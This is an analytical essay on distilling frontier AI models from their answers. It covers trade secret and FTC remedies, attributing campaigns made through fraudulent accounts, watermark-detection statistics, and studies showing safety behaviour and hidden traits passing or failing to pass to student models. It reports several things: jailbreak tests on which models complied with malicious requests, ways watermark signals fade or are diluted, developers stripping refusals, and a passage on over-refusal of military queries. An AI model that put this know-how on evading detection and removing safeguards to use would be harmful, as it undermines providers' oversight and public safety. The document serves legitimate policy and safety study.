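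Suspicion alone may not be enough to support a trade secret claim. xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's employees and encouraged them to take source code and other confidential information. A judge dismissed the suit for the second time in June 2026. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* says that xAI had failed to plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), the judge held that asking a new employee to discuss past work isn't the same as encouraging theft. If courts treat a company that hired the employees this way, a stranger who downloads a cleaned and relabelled dataset should be safer still. Legal Layer, which generally favours providers, calls proving such a stranger's knowledge "an incredibly high bar".

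People who helped with the original taking are easier to hold liable. In *Compulife*, one defendant said he had hardly been involved, but his company and insurance licence had supported the business that used the quotes. The court held him and the other defendants each liable for the whole loss.

Someone who only runs the student model has another defence. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), a California appeals court considered software that a supplier had allegedly built with stolen source code. Intel had run the finished software but had never seen the code, and the court held that it hadn't used the secret. The court compared Intel to someone who eats a pie without knowing the recipe. On that reasoning, a hospital that runs a student model isn't using any secret that went into training the model, even after receiving a warning letter. A company that uses the secret material to train or modify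 student models is more likely to be using the secret in the legal sense.

EU law is better for the provider here. The Trade Secrets Directive makes it unlawful to sell or import goods whose design or functioning "significantly benefits" from an unlawfully obtained secret, if the seller or importer knew or should have known of this. Courts can order such goods recalled or destroyed. The provider wouldn't have to show that the seller had ever seen the secret. But the provider would still need to have a secret, and it isn't clear that downloadable weights count as goods.

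Publishing the student may also end the trade secret claim. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, the owners of a secret DVD encryption system sued a man who had reposted a program for defeating it. A California appeals court lifted the injunction in 2004 because the information had spread so widely that it was probably no longer secret. A provider might argue that the teacher's secrets remain secret because a published student reveals them only indirectly, but that would make it harder to explain how the people running the student are using them.

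### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission has required companies to delete models, the remedy a provider would most want. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, over claims that the company had misled users about facial recognition and kept photos after people deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and any models or algorithms it had developed with them. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built with data it had allegedly collected from children without their parents' permission.

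These orders covered models because a company had used photos or children's records to build them, even though the models contained no obvious copies of that data. An order in the same terms could cover a student model, and the Commission wouldn't have to show that the student was a derivative work or that anyone owned the answers it was trained on.

But only the Commission can seek such an order under its own powers. It would have to find an unfair or deceptive practice, and its deletion cases have concerned harm to the public. A distiller who opens accounts under false names deceives the provider, a large company that can sue for itself. Everalbum and Weight Watchers also agreed to their orders, so neither case tested the remedy against a company that resisted.

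The Commission's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid went further. It required the company to delete algorithms developed with certain customers' images and to tell third parties to delete theirs. A similar order could make a distiller ask everyone who had downloaded the student model to delete it, but it wouldn't require them to comply.

Deletion would also leave no student for the teacher's acceptable-use terms to govern. A provider more worried about weapons work than competition might prefer a settlement that lets the developer keep the student if she accepts those terms and imposes them on her own customers. Her obligation would come from the settlement, which would not bind people who already had copies of the student.

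## Proving that one model was trained on another

A provider that wants to enforce a restriction on a student model has to show that the student learned from its teacher. The provider can check its own access records for who sent prompts and when, or look for traces of the teacher in the student's answers.

### Anthropic's accusations of February 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all complained of distillation in February 2026. Google cited 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

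Anthropic said it had identified each company with "high confidence" from IP addresses, request metadata and other technical signs. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and linked metadata in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests matched its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

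Anthropic didn't publish the records behind these statements, such as logs, account names or real prompts. It published an approximation of one prompt, but no tests of the finished student models. It may have good reasons for withholding the details, since they could help the accused companies avoid detection, but outsiders can't check the attributions.

Anthropic's logs would be strong evidence in court of who had used Claude and whether they had broken its terms, but weaker evidence that they had trained a model on its answers. A company might instead have used the answers to test its own models, or to write ordinary software, as American agencies later said MiniMax did with Claude Code.

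### The September advisory and the replies

In an advisory issued on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. The agencies listed the teacher models for most of the companies and often named the student model too. For example, they said that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 and GPT-4o to train Kimi K2.

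These claims are much more specific than Anthropic's because they connect particular teachers to particular students. But the agencies presented them as findings, without logs, sample answers or test results. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) also points out that the advisory gives no direct evidence for its statement that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

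A defendant's lawyer would ask about two odd details in the agencies' account. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1's release in January. DeepSeek kept updating V3, so the agencies may have had a later version in mind. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so training on its answers wouldn't normally breach anything.

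DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report ABC News published as *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's foreign ministry urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears". According to a Chinese state media report, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), the commerce ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. A company sued for breach of contract could not defend itself by showing that distillation is common.

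The most specific reply came from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, in a personal post after a White House adviser accused the company in July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, quotes Xian's sarcastic remark that Fable 5 went public on 1 July and Kimi K3 launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. This is a good argument against K3 owing most of its ability to Fable 5, but it doesn't rule out some late training on Fable 5's answers or training on older Claude models. Anthropic has since reported a Moonshot campaign against Claude that ran from May to July, according to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026).

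### How much Claude's answers helped

The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, disagrees. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay on the site Interconnects responding to Anthropic's February figures, he thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model and were probably the work of a small team.

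Lambert took the other two companies more seriously. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, with MiniMax collecting most of them. By comparison, Olmo 3's developers used about 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. So the Claude data could have meaningfully improved the student models, though he didn't consider it a crucial factor. He noted that answers from a strong teacher model sometimes make a student worse, and that working out how to use them is a research problem.

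In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that distillation is becoming less important because developers now get more of a model's performance from reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own attempts and learns from their scores. Copied answers can start that process, especially in a subject new to the student, but the developer still has a lot of work to do. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no impact as a teacher on Kimi K3, given the dates. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also calls the effect of distillation oversold, but accepts that synthetic data from the best models is a good way to start training a model to reason.

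Both sides are estimating the effect of the disputed answers without access to the student model's training. Only the student's developer could run the clean test, which would be to train the same model again without those answers. A provider wouldn't need that test to prove a breach of its training ban, but the result would help in calculating damages.

### Students that name the wrong developer

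People often suspect distillation when a model names another company as its maker. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models did this. Lambert thinks Chinese models say they are Claude because they were trained on Claude's answers and learned phrases that recur in them.

But there are innocent explanations. The web is full of text written by chatbots and of people quoting and discussing them, so a developer who trains on web pages will pick up some of this without prompting the teacher. When iFlytek's Spark model appeared to say that OpenAI had built it, the company blamed widely used public data, according to *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024). The same paper reports that Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese, probably because of Chinese web pages in its training data rather than because Google deliberately trained it on Baidu's model.

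A model that did learn from another can also lack this sign. Microsoft openly used GPT-generated data to build Phi-4, yet Phi-4 didn't get the highest score on an identity test in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025). The paper suggests Microsoft had cleaned up the data about the model's identity. Models also invent answers about themselves. A wrong name is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but it would prove very little in court.

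### Similar writing

A better test compares the student's writing with that of many possible teachers. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, all three detectors attributed text from Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 almost entirely to Claude, and text from MiniMax M2.5 mostly to Claude. One detector, Claude Fable 5.2, was familiar with earlier models from these companies, so its errors suggest that the newer releases write differently from their predecessors.

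The change also fits the reported dates. Anthropic accused MiniMax in the month M2.5 came out, and it reported a 17-day campaign by Z.AI in June and July, shortly before GLM-5.3 came out in August. This makes the accusations more believable, although Anthropic supplied the dates.

Similar writing still doesn't show where the similarity came from. A developer might have trained on a public dataset of Claude's answers, like the downloader in case 2, or on the answers of another model that already wrote like Claude. GLM-5.3 came out a month after Kimi K3 and could in principle have picked up the style from it. An expert could tell a court that a student model writes much more like Claude than like GPT, but would struggle to say that its developer must have used Claude itself.

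### Watermarks and a worked example

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. A model often has several good options for the next word and normally chooses among them at random. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding words determine the choice. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can check for it. Researchers call a watermark "radioactive" if a student model trained on watermarked answers picks up some of the pattern.

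In the simplest kind of watermark, the key selects some of the possible next words for a secret list, and the teacher favours those words. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes the test as counting how often a suspect model chooses listed words.

Suppose the list covers a quarter of the choices, so a model that knows nothing of the key should land on it 25 per cent of the time. The provider examines 1,000 words of the student's answers and finds 300 on the list, where chance predicts 250. The standard deviation of the count is √(1,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 13.7, so

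z = (300 − 250) / 13.7 ≈ 3.65

An innocent model would score this high or higher about once in 8,000 tests.

That calculation treats the 1,000 words as independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the student writes "and therefore" 50 times, and "therefore" happens to be on the list after "and". The provider then counts one coincidence 50 times. If it counts the phrase once, the result drops to 251 of 951 words, z falls to about 1, and a model that wasn't trained on the provider's output would score as high in about one test in six. *TextSeal* (2026), a paper on a watermark from Meta, counts each combination of a word and its preceding context only once for this reason. A suspect model may also raise the count by copying listed words from a watermarked passage that the examiner gives it.

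Testing more models makes a false match more likely. If a provider tests 8,000 innocent models, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will produce a 1-in-8,000 result. The usual correction is to multiply the probability by the number of tests, so a provider that found such a result after testing 100 models should report a probability of about 1 in 80.

The same applies to keys, because a provider that could choose its key after seeing the student's answers could keep trying keys until one matched. Some keys are also more prone to false alarms. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) tried 100 keys on each of its clean models, and all the false alarms came from the same two keys. A court should want evidence that the provider fixed its key in advance and tested it on many clean models.

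That paper also tried one key on each of ten clean models and got no false alarms, but ten models are too few to show that the false-positive rate is low. If the true rate were 26 per cent, ten clean results in a row would still happen about one time in 20. With 100 clean results in a row, the equivalent rate would be about 3 per cent. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) ran 100 trials with students trained on marked answers and 100 with students trained on unmarked ones. TextSeal's developers checked their test on a million Wikipedia passages, but that measures how often it wrongly flags human text, not how often it wrongly flags a model.

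### Detection rates in experiments

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) report the largest of these experiments in *Watermark Basins*, also from Meta. They watermarked a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's solutions to maths problems and used them to train 1,200 student models of 24 kinds, with between 135 million and 8.2 billion parameters each.

The test measures how training on the student's answers would change a small reference model, rather than counting listed words. It compares this change with those that the teacher's answers would cause under the real key and under 999 decoy keys. If the student never saw the watermark, the real key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

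At that false-positive rate, the new test caught far more students than an older test based on word choices:

| Preceding tokens used by the watermark | New test | Older test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 45% | 1.3% |

Most of the students it missed had failed to learn the maths, so they weren't much use to anyone. But these were favourable conditions, since every training answer carried the watermark and the examiners knew to ask about maths. When Chang and colleagues varied these conditions, using the three-token watermark and accepting 1 per cent false positives, they found large differences:

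- **Share of marked data.** With 10 per cent or less of the answers marked, the test did no better than chance. With 75 per cent, it caught over 90 per cent of students.
- **Subject.** The test caught 83 per cent of one group of students with problems like those they had trained on, 10 per cent with simpler maths problems and 1 per cent with ordinary chat. A clean result in one subject therefore doesn't clear a model.
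- **Type of watermark.** SynthID, a Google method, gave 96 per cent.

The first of these results matters for the Chinese companies, whose Claude data may have been a small part of a much larger training set. The experiment kept the total at 1,900 answers, so 10 per cent was only 190. It didn't test whether millions of marked answers would go undetected if they made up the same share of a huge dataset.

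Further training on unmarked text also weakened the signal. After supervised fine-tuning on general reasoning, the test identified only 1 per cent of students, no better than chance, even with the easiest watermark. Reinforcement learning had little effect on the signal.

Other experiments also found that student models pick up their teachers' watermarks. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 40,000 watermarked passages from each of two teachers. Its test flagged 79.2 and 81.1 per cent of the students' texts, compared with 1.4 and 1.3 per cent of texts from students of unmarked teachers. Results for image models are mixed. *BitMark* (2025) describes a watermark that remains detectable in a second model trained on the first one's pictures, but it cites earlier work in which watermarks from diffusion models, a common type of image generator, did not remain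 detectable.

### Claude's watermark

Anthropic announced on 14 August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text, mainly to comply with the EU's AI Act. The watermark uses a version of SynthID, which did well in Chang's experiment. But the announcement came after all the campaigns Anthropic described in February and after Kimi K3's release, so it can't settle those disputes.

Watermarking is also weak in some of the areas that interest distillers most. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the mark is sparse in factual passages and in code, because a model has little choice of words when only one is correct. Coding was one of the main targets of the campaigns that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax. DeepSeek allegedly used Claude partly to grade answers, and a bare score contains hardly any words to mark. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026)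 found that a watermark can pass to a student through a teacher's scores alone, which may solve the grading problem.

Claude's watermark identifies Claude but not the customer. If a student model carries the watermark, the test gives the same result whether the student's developer opened the account herself, as in case 1, or downloaded the answers from a stranger, as in case 2. That result would support a claim that the student was trained on Claude's text, but not that its developer had accepted Anthropic's terms.

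### Using the evidence in court

The chance that a flagged student is innocent depends partly on how many of the tested models learned from the teacher, so a result of 1 in 1,000 doesn't mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of innocence. Suppose a provider tests 1,000 models, of which ten learned from its teacher. At a 5 per cent false positive rate, Chang's test on the easiest watermark would catch about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 50 others. At 0.1 per cent, it would catch about eight and wrongly flag one. The stricter result could persuade a civil court, which usually asks only whether something is more likely than not, but the looser one shouldn't persuade anybody without other evidence.

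American federal judges can consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence, so a provider would need controls to estimate that rate. *RedAct* (2026) recommends testing an unmarked student with the real key and a marked student with the wrong key. Even then, *RedAct* treats a match as evidence of reuse, not proof of ownership.

In case 1, the provider can combine its access records with a watermark test. The records show that the customer collected 50,000 answers, and the watermark suggests that her student model learned from answers like them. If the provider kept copies of the answers and the student's weights are public, it can also feed those exact answers to the student and check which words the student predicts next. Chang's team ran a test of this kind on students whose watermark signal had faded after further training. With the easiest watermark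 and a 1 per cent false positive rate, it caught 82 per cent of the group for which the ordinary test had become no better than chance.

The provider might not need to win on watermark evidence alone. Once it has made a plausible claim, a court can order the student's developer to hand over the training data, which would be much better proof than any watermark. xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI failed at the plausibility stage. A good watermark result could get a provider past that stage, if the developer is somewhere the court can reach.

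### A student of the student

Something like case 3, where a second developer trains on a student's answers, may already have happened. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its Inkling model. If Kimi K2.5 learned from Claude, which nobody has publicly proved, Inkling could carry traces of Claude even though Thinking Machines took nothing directly from Claude.

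The signal is likely to be much weaker by the second student. In the worked example, suppose 50 per cent of the teacher's words are on the secret list, 25 points above chance, and 30 per cent of the first student's are, 5 points above chance. If the second student also keeps a fifth of the excess, it uses listed words 26 per cent of the time, and the provider needs about 25,000 words instead of 1,000 to get the same z of 3.65. These retention rates are invented, and real ones could be higher or lower. But when the excess is only one point, a few frequently used phrases could easily produce the same result in a model with no connection to the teacher.

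The second developer may also have mixed the student model's answers with other data, chosen a different subject or trained further on unmarked text, all of which made detection harder in Chang's experiment. Whoever ran the student model has the relevant access logs, so if the second developer downloaded its weights and ran it on her own computers, only she has them.

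## Whether safe behaviour passes from teacher to student

A provider can prove that a student model learned from its teacher without knowing whether the student refuses the same requests. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". Two months later, the White House said in a memo that distillation campaigns let foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. Maldonado wrote more cautiously in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* that distilled models "may" keep a system's capabilities while losing its guardrails.

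In experiments, student models often become more willing to answer harmful requests, sometimes even after training on thousands of refusals. But the size of the change varies a lot, and some students have become safer.

### What a student can copy

Refusals can be used as training data, like any other answer. If a customer asks the teacher how to make a nerve agent and saves the refusal, she can use it to train a student to refuse too. She may even be able to avoid passing on the teacher's over-caution. The teacher in *SafeSteer* (2026) refused nearly all of a set of harmless requests, but its student learned to be safer without becoming over-cautious.

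Most distillers have little reason to collect refusals. The campaigns Anthropic described targeted reasoning, tool use and coding, and models rarely refuse ordinary coding questions. A developer who wants working code will probably delete any refusals that turn up, along with other useless answers.

The student may already refuse some harmful requests before distillation, because its developer usually starts from a model trained to refuse them. Distillation changes that model's weights, so it can also damage refusals that did not come from the teacher.

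Other safeguards run outside the teacher, so even an exact copy of its weights would lack them. Providers use separate programs, called classifiers, to block dangerous prompts and answers, and they monitor accounts for misuse. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, says that people who run open models on their own machines have no such "risk control system" and advises developers to add one.

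### Harmful compliance before and after distillation

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on harmless instructions, each with a larger model from its own family as the teacher. After training, all three students complied more often with the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set.

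Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to make three student models safer by training them on the replies of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. On MultiJail, a separate multilingual test, o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1 per cent of prompts. The students gave unsafe answers more often than o1-mini did, and more often than they had before the training.

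| Experiment | Student | Test | Unsafe answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budathoki and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% |
| Budathoki and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 19.6% |
| Budathoki and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 30.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | MultiJail | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | MultiJail | 5.0% | 21.6% |
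| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | MultiJail | 5.7% | 8.3% |

The increase for Llama-3-8B was small enough to be due to chance, but the other two MultiJail increases appeared again when Zhang and colleagues repeated the training.

Zhang's result is surprising, since most of the training examples were refusals. A judge model classed 57 per cent of o1-mini's replies as simple refusals and 33 per cent as borderline, meaning safe but discussing the dangerous subject in some detail. Zhang and colleagues suspect that borderline replies weaken a model's existing refusals. Removing the borderline replies lowered the rate of unsafe answers for two models, which supports this explanation. The students also got worse at school maths (Llama's score fell from 70 to 63 per cent), so the training may instead have damaged much of what they already knew.

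The HarmBench figures come from training in a chat format, with markers that show who is speaking. When both teacher and student used plain text instead, Llama's rate still rose to 29.8 per cent, but Qwen's barely moved. Budathoki and colleagues attribute this mostly to the student's format. Their results for Llama and Gemma don't fit that explanation very well, because the rates changed little when only the teacher or only the student used the chat format. Whatever the reason, a formatting choice that looks unrelated to safety can have a large effect on it.

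Budathoki's student models also learned from the teacher's word probabilities and the dataset's reference answers, so they weren't trained by the black-box distillation that an API customer could carry out. These experiments also don't show that distillation is worse for safety than other training. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on harmless data chosen by people also made models less safe.

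### The small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek built its small R1 models on Qwen and Llama weights, so researchers can compare these students with both their teacher and their starting weights.

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested six models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese. On average they refused 59.4 per cent of risky questions, against 60.7 per cent for the models they started from. The average fell further on a second measure of refusal, from 55.6 to 50.7 per cent, but harmful answers also fell, from 5.6 to 3.1 per cent. R1 itself refused 67.6 per cent in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), which appears to have used the same questions. So the students refused about as often as their starting models and did not acquire their teacher's higher refusal rate.

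*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) also found mixed results when it compared models distilled from reasoning teachers with ordinary instruction-trained ones. On harmless prompts, the distilled models produced stereotypes about twice as often (10.5 per cent against 4.9). But they were better at protecting private information, and in one test they leaked it 49.7 per cent of the time, compared with 96.5 per cent for the instruction-trained models.

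Further training can make R1's students much safer. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter student fully refused 26.5 per cent of the unsafe prompts in one test, and 81.0 per cent after added safety training. The 14-billion-parameter student went from 24.5 to 87.0 per cent. Distillation from a second teacher can also provide some of the safety a student lacks. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a smaller R1 student became 25.3 per cent safer after training on answers from a Qwen model, although its reasoning got worse.

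### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get round refusals, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

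CAISI has published less about refusals in Moonshot's Kimi models. Its December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking covered the model's abilities and political censorship but not its safeguards. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from trying to write exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws. K3 also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts.

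GLM-5.2 did better. Its developer, Z.AI, is another company that American agencies accused of distillation. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used a public jailbreak. But it never refused during ten exploit-writing tasks that lacked such wording, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

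These tests can't show that distillation caused the weaknesses, because CAISI compared finished models from different companies, which had different starting weights, training data and safety training. A direct test would be to retrain the student without the disputed answers, which only its developer could do. Even Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which favours sanctions, accepts that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular company's models.

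In the GLM-5.2 refusal tests, CAISI ran the American models with their external safeguards on, but ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without any. The 2025 tests likewise used DeepSeek's downloaded weights rather than the company's own service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. This is a reasonable way to measure what a criminal could do with each model, since anyone can run the Chinese ones without safeguards, but it doesn't show whether a student learned fewer refusals than its teacher.

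When CAISI tested the American models' abilities, it switched off their external safeguards "to reduce refusals". Some of the refusals customers get must therefore come from software that a student model can't copy.

Moonshot has since tried a different safeguard. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October, while keeping general coding skills. Unlike a classifier, this protection stays with the weights when somebody downloads them. If it works, a student should learn fewer hacking skills from K3.1 Pro's answers.

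### Subliminal learning

Students can also pick up traits from answers that seem unrelated to those traits. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment. A researcher tells a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and has it continue lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". The researcher then trains a student on the lists alone and asks about its favourite animal. Some students choose cats, with replies like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

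In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) found that reliable transfer mostly required the teacher and student to share a base model. A likely reason is that the instruction about cats slightly changes how the teacher picks numbers, in a way that depends on its weights. A student that starts with the same weights can reproduce those choices most easily by also shifting towards cats. In a model with different weights, the same choices may be unrelated to cats.

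Cloud's team found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a Qwen model. Other researchers have since found it in a small Gemma model. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. This explanation is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

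Later experiments have come closer to ordinary distillation. Tang and Yen cite work in which traits passed through paraphrased text, and other work in which unsafe behaviour passed between agents from different model families even though researchers had cleaned the training records. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) examines how the transfer grows as the teacher's safety gets worse, a question Cloud's team left open. Its method weakens a teacher's refusals by adjustable amounts.

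### Correct answers that change a student's choices

Tang and Yen tested whether ordinary, correct answers can also carry a trait. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, making one more willing to accept harm to people and the other more careful to avoid it. Both versions then answered the same reasoning and science questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version had answered correctly, so the training data contained no harmful requests or refusals. They used these answers to train three smaller models with different starting weights.

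The students then took a test called ManagerBench, which makes a model choose between pursuing its work goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. A Qwen2.5 student of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided the harm in 58.7 per cent of scenarios, compared with 31.0 per cent for a student of the harm-accepting teacher. For IBM's Granite model, the figures were 51.5 and 28.1 per cent. Students of the unmodified teacher fell in between.

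A developer reading the training answers would probably have noticed nothing unusual, because the two teachers would have chosen different next words at only about 2 per cent of positions, often at ordinary words such as "how" and "held". When Tang and Yen excluded those positions from training, the gap between the two Granite students shrank from 23.5 points to 9.5, and the gap between the Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. A gap also remained when another model rewrote the answers.

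Further safety training had mixed effects. Teaching the students to prefer safer answers made them avoid harm more often, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still did so less often than the others. Plain fine-tuning on a safety dataset had the opposite effect, as it had for Zhang and colleagues. In a Qwen student of the unmodified teacher, compliance with HarmBench requests rose from 21 per cent to 60 per cent.

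The transfer was weaker when Tang and Yen used a Mistral model as the teacher, and the Granite students then hardly differed. They trained their students as adapters, small sets of added weights, so the LoRA objection may apply to this experiment too.

The two teachers' students didn't differ consistently on HarmBench or SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, but they made quite different choices when a goal conflicted with someone's safety. A developer who compared only their refusals could have concluded that they were equally safe. Comparing a student's refusals with its teacher's, the simplest test of whether safe behaviour survives distillation, can therefore miss an important difference.

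Both safe and unsafe traits can pass from teacher to student unnoticed. A company that trains a student only on maths and code from a cautious teacher might get a more cautious student than it wanted. A careful developer who trains a student on correct answers from a teacher that someone has tampered with might get one that takes risks that never appeared in the data.

### Neglect, intent and missing terms

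Suppose a customer trains a student on 50,000 maths and coding answers and publishes it without checking how it responds to harmful requests. The student is unsafe because of her neglect, but an acceptable-use term wouldn't have prevented this, because she hasn't used either model for anything harmful. A duty to test the student or keep the teacher's safeguards might have helped, but that is a different kind of restriction.

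Another developer makes her student unsafe on purpose, which is the situation the White House memo describes. She might delete every refusal from the dataset, or remove refusals from the finished weights, which CAISI warns is possible with any open-weight model. An ordinary acceptable-use term would cover her if she had the teacher write harmful training material, but not if she collected harmless answers and then altered her own student. A term that extended to students, as OpenRAIL's does, might give the provider a contract claim against her, but it probably would not deter someone already using false accounts.

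People also remove refusals for lawful reasons. Maldonado points out that the US Defense Department's 2026 AI strategy calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". She cites research in which commercial models refused up to 98 per cent of operationally relevant military queries, and says these refusals create pressure to use training to get around the restrictions.

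A student can also be as safe as its teacher even though no terms bind anyone who holds it, as could happen with the downloader in case 2. An acceptable-use term would matter most here, if it could reach the downloader and the student's users. For example, a user could ask the student for a polite email about an unpaid invoice and send it to people who owe nothing. The student is unlikely to refuse, because the request looks harmless, but a term could still forbid the fraud and give the provider grounds to sue the user. A term could also do this for users of the neglected or deliberately altered student, though it wouldn't make either model refuse anything.

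## Laws and other controls that can reach a distilled model

A statute can bind a student model's developer or users even if they haven't agreed to any terms or copied anything. Lawmakers can base duties on which model the student learned from, an approach New York took in December 2025 and dropped three months later. They can also base duties on what the student can do, as the EU's AI Act does. The Act already applies to large students, regardless of which models they learned from. A bill in Congress would base duties on how the student's developer obtained the teacher's answers, but it had apparently not become law by mid-November 2026. None of these measures requires anyone to follow a teacher's acceptable-use terms.

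### New York's deleted clause

New York's RAISE Act sets safety duties for developers of the most powerful models, and its first version expressly covered distillation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a "frontier model" as either a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model produced by "applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" at a compute cost above $5 million. It defined knowledge distillation as any supervised technique that used a larger model, "or the output of a larger artificial intelligence model", to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. This definition applied regardless of who owned the output or whether the smaller model's developer had accepted any terms.

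The clause had limited reach because the Act's duties fell only on a "large developer", defined as someone who had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for such models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a frontier model would have made another frontier model but would have had no duties under the Act. The clause also covered only models distilled from a teacher that had itself passed the 10<sup>26</sup> test, so it excluded a model distilled from a student model.

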